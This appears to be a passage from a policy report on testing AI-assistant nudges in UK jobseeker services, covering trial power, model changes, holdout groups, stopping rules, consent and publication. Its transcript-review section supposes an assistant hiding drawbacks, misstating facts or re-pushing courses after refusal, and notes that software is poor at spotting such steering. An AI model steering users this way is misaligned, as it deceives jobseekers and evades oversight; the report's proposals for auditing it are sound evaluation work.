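A nudge can help most people and harm a few. Suppose a tenth of jobseekers read English with difficulty, and the prompt to pick a day confuses them, so fewer of them start a course. A trial with 12,000 people in each group would include 1,200 of these jobseekers per group. It would reliably detect a fall of about 4 percentage points among them but would probably miss a fall of 1.4 points. To detect the smaller fall reliably, the trial would need about 11,200 of them in each group, or about 112,000 people per group if it recruits from all users in proportion.

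*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends recruiting extra people from small groups and adjusting for this when estimating the overall effect. With 11,200 poor readers and 12,000 other jobseekers in each trial group, the trial would need about 46,000 people in total instead of 224,000. But the service would still need about 224,000 users to find that many poor readers. The department would also have to find out who reads poorly, by asking jobseekers or using their records.

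The department could also accept more false alarms when it looks for harm, since wrongly pausing a reminder does little damage. If it tests only for a fall and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm, it needs over 40% fewer people.

A trial should name in advance the two or three groups it will test. If it tests ten groups at the 5% level and the nudge affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. If a trial finds no significant harm in a small group, the report should include how large a harm the trial could have missed.

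### Reading the transcripts

Enrolment figures can't show whether the assistant tells the truth, and users are poor at noticing when it doesn't. People from outside the team should read a random sample of conversations from every group in the trial. They should check facts against official sources and look for omissions, such as mentioning the drawbacks of lorry driving but not those of care work. They should also note whether the assistant brought up a course again after the jobseeker said no.

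If one conversation in 100 contains a serious error, a random sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one such error. Reading the sample takes 25 hours at five minutes per conversation. If the error occurs in one conversation in 1,000, the same chance of finding it requires a sample of 3,000, which takes 250 hours to read. Software can scan every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a person, but the random sample is still necessary because existing software is poor at spotting hidden steering.

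Conversations about work soon turn to health, debt and children, so checking transcripts intrudes on privacy more than any other part of the trial. The department should remove names from the transcripts before anyone reads them, delete the transcripts after a fixed period and keep them away from staff who decide on benefit penalties.

### When the supplier changes the model

HM Treasury notes that what an experiment tests normally needs to stay the same throughout. But AI services keep changing, and GDS has said it will keep evaluating new models for GOV.UK Chat. A result for one model may not hold for the next, as the persuasion experiments showed.

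The department's contract should therefore let it keep the same model while it recruits people for a trial, and require notice of any change. But keeping an old model could delay improvements, and a security fix can't wait. Blumenau and colleagues suggest writing "what if" rules into the analysis plan, mainly for problems with data, and such rules would work here too. For example, the plan could say that if the model changes halfway through, the analysts will report results from before and after the change separately.

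Each new model needs a retest, but not always a full trial. The team could start by putting the same few hundred questions to the old and new models and comparing which courses each one lists first, which it leaves out and how strongly it recommends them. Simulated jobseekers can also help the team choose what to test on people, but they can't replace that test. The OECD's *Behavioural science* describes a test in the United Arab Emirates in which AI personas identified the most effective messages but often overestimated their impact. If the two models behave differently, the department should run them side by side with real users before switching. Changes to the assistant's instructions or to how it ranks search results can matter just as much, so they need the same check.

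A permanent holdout group makes this testing easier. Suppose 200,000 jobseekers use the assistant each year, and a random 5% get the same answers without the nudge. Those 10,000 people are enough to detect an effect of about 1.1 percentage points over the year. Without them, the department couldn't tell whether enrolment rose because of the nudge or because a local factory closed. If the nudge adds 1.4 points, withholding it from them means about 140 fewer people start a course each year. The software should pick a new group every year so that the same people don't keep missing out.

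### When to switch a nudge off

The department should decide before launch what would make it stop the nudge. For example, it might pause the application prompt if the prompt leads poor readers to start fewer courses, if more people drop out, or if reviewers find that the assistant is misstating job prospects. Texas put death counts on its road signs for years before researchers showed that they were causing crashes, and nobody had set a limit in advance.

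Frequent checks catch harm sooner but produce more false alarms. A team that checks its results five times, and stops at the first difference to pass the 5% test, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect when there is none. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The department should apply that correction to signs of benefit, so that it doesn't declare success after a lucky month, but act on weaker evidence of harm. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the enrolment target should be able to switch the nudge off, though they will occasionally switch off one that works.

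### Do people have to agree to a trial?

According to HM Treasury, people should take part in an evaluation only with informed consent. They need to understand its purpose, their role and what will happen to their data, and they must be free to withdraw. This is simple enough in an interview, but harder when software shows two versions of a list to thousands of people who only wanted to look up a course. The law often allows such a test without asking them. Asking everyone can also skew the sample. If only 30% agree, they will probably be the people who trust the department most, and the trial won't show how the nudge affects the others.

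The kind of consent a trial needs should depend on what people could lose. A notice in the app, an easy way to opt out and approval from the ethics committee seem enough for a trial that compares two fair ways of ordering a list. Before testing persuasion by argument, the department should ask each person's permission and explain that it will choose at random whether they hear the case for a course or just the facts. The results will then apply only to people willing to be persuaded, but the department shouldn't be persuading anyone else. It should never hide a deadline or a grant from the comparison group in any trial.

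HM Treasury also tells departments to protect information about who declined to take part. In a jobcentre, that means the work coach must not find out that a claimant refused.

### What nudge units registered and published

The American nudge units show that a government can keep good records of its trials. The *OES Evaluation Policy*, from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, sets out six review stages. Staff commit to an analysis plan before they work with the data, and a colleague outside the project checks the code that randomly assigns people. The office posts its plans online and publishes a report on every trial. It has reported that a third of its completed evaluations had null results, which academic journals rarely publish.

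BIT's North American office was less open to outsiders. According to a 2022 draft by DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, it recorded every trial's protocol, power calculation and result, whatever the outcome, but kept these records in internal registries. Maier and colleagues wanted to check the office's plans against its reports but could not get the records.

In their *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos looked at the 16 trials that became academic papers. Significant results were much more likely to be written up, as in the rest of the literature. Yet the nudges in those 16 trials had an average effect of 0.97 percentage points, slightly below the average for all the trials. Because the trials were so large, favoring significant results did little to inflate the average. Publishing every result matters most when trials are small, as the first trials of state assistants probably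 will be.

British rules require a department to publish a report within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. A department embarrassed by the results could delay agreeing one, so the registered plan should include a publication date. HM Treasury suggests getting ministers' offices to accept the publication plan at the start, before anyone knows the results. A report on an assistant should also name the model and print its instructions, because nobody can interpret or repeat the trial without them. The supplier may object that this helps its competitors.

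### Why cities ignored their own results

Good evidence often has little influence on what a government does. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials that BIT had run with 30 American cities. Over the year from March 2021, they asked each department whether it had used any of the tested messages since the trial. The cities had adopted a nudge after only 27% of the trials.

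The trial results had surprisingly little effect on whether cities adopted the nudges. Cities adopted 30% of the nudges that had a significant positive effect, 25% of those with a positive but uncertain effect, and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one. In a policy brief on the study, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) reported that experts had expected these figures to range from 47% down to 11%. The study covered only 73 trials, too few to rule out a moderate influence. Adoption was 38% for the third of trials with the largest effects and 17% for the third with the smallest, though that gap could be due to chance.

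Whether a city kept a nudge after its trial depended most on whether it already sent the letter or email. When a trial changed an existing message, the city kept the new version 67% of the time, in 14 of 21 trials. When a trial created a new message, the city kept it 12% of the time, in 6 of 52 trials. The gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and when the researchers compared trials within the same city. The researchers think the main cause is inertia, because an existing letter goes out anyway but somebody has to arrange to send a new one. City staff said they most needed their leaders to make adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes. As a result, the cities got only about a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every nudge that worked.

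Inertia would probably keep a state assistant's nudges going, because each one stays in its instructions until somebody takes it out. This would preserve useless nudges as well as good ones, and the cities adopted 4 of the 16 nudges that had shown no benefit. Each nudge should therefore have an expiry date, after which the software removes it unless the latest holdout results justify keeping it.

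### Is this stricter than the rules for ordinary policy?

A department could fairly object that nobody tests other policies this thoroughly. Ministers can cut a benefit or close a jobcentre without an ethics committee or a holdout group. Even in 2025, just over 34% of the government's major projects had good evaluation plans, up from 8% in 2019, according to the Evaluation Task Force, the British government unit that promotes evaluation. If officials must run a year of trials before sending a reminder but none before cutting a benefit, those who want quick results may prefer the cut.

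HM Treasury says that all policies should have proportionate evaluation, so on paper the standard is not so different. Where other policies are tested poorly, their testing should be improved rather than copied. There is also a good reason to test nudges more strictly. People notice a benefit cut and can complain or vote against it, but a jobseeker can't tell that the order of a list changed her mind. Her MP can't tell either, so a trial may be the only way to find out. Trials are also much easier to run on software than on a jobcentre closure.

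But the objection is right that the burden of testing should match the risk. For a reminder people have asked for, it should be enough to register the aim, keep a small holdout group and publish the result, and software can automate most of these steps. The full protocol makes sense for persuasion by argument, or for any nudge that people could lose money by following.

The rules should also apply whether or not a department calls something a nudge. If only declared nudges need testing, a department can avoid scrutiny by describing its list of courses as neutral and never checking which ones people choose. Whenever an assistant helps people choose between courses, benefits or treatments, the department should at least have to publish how many people choose each option.
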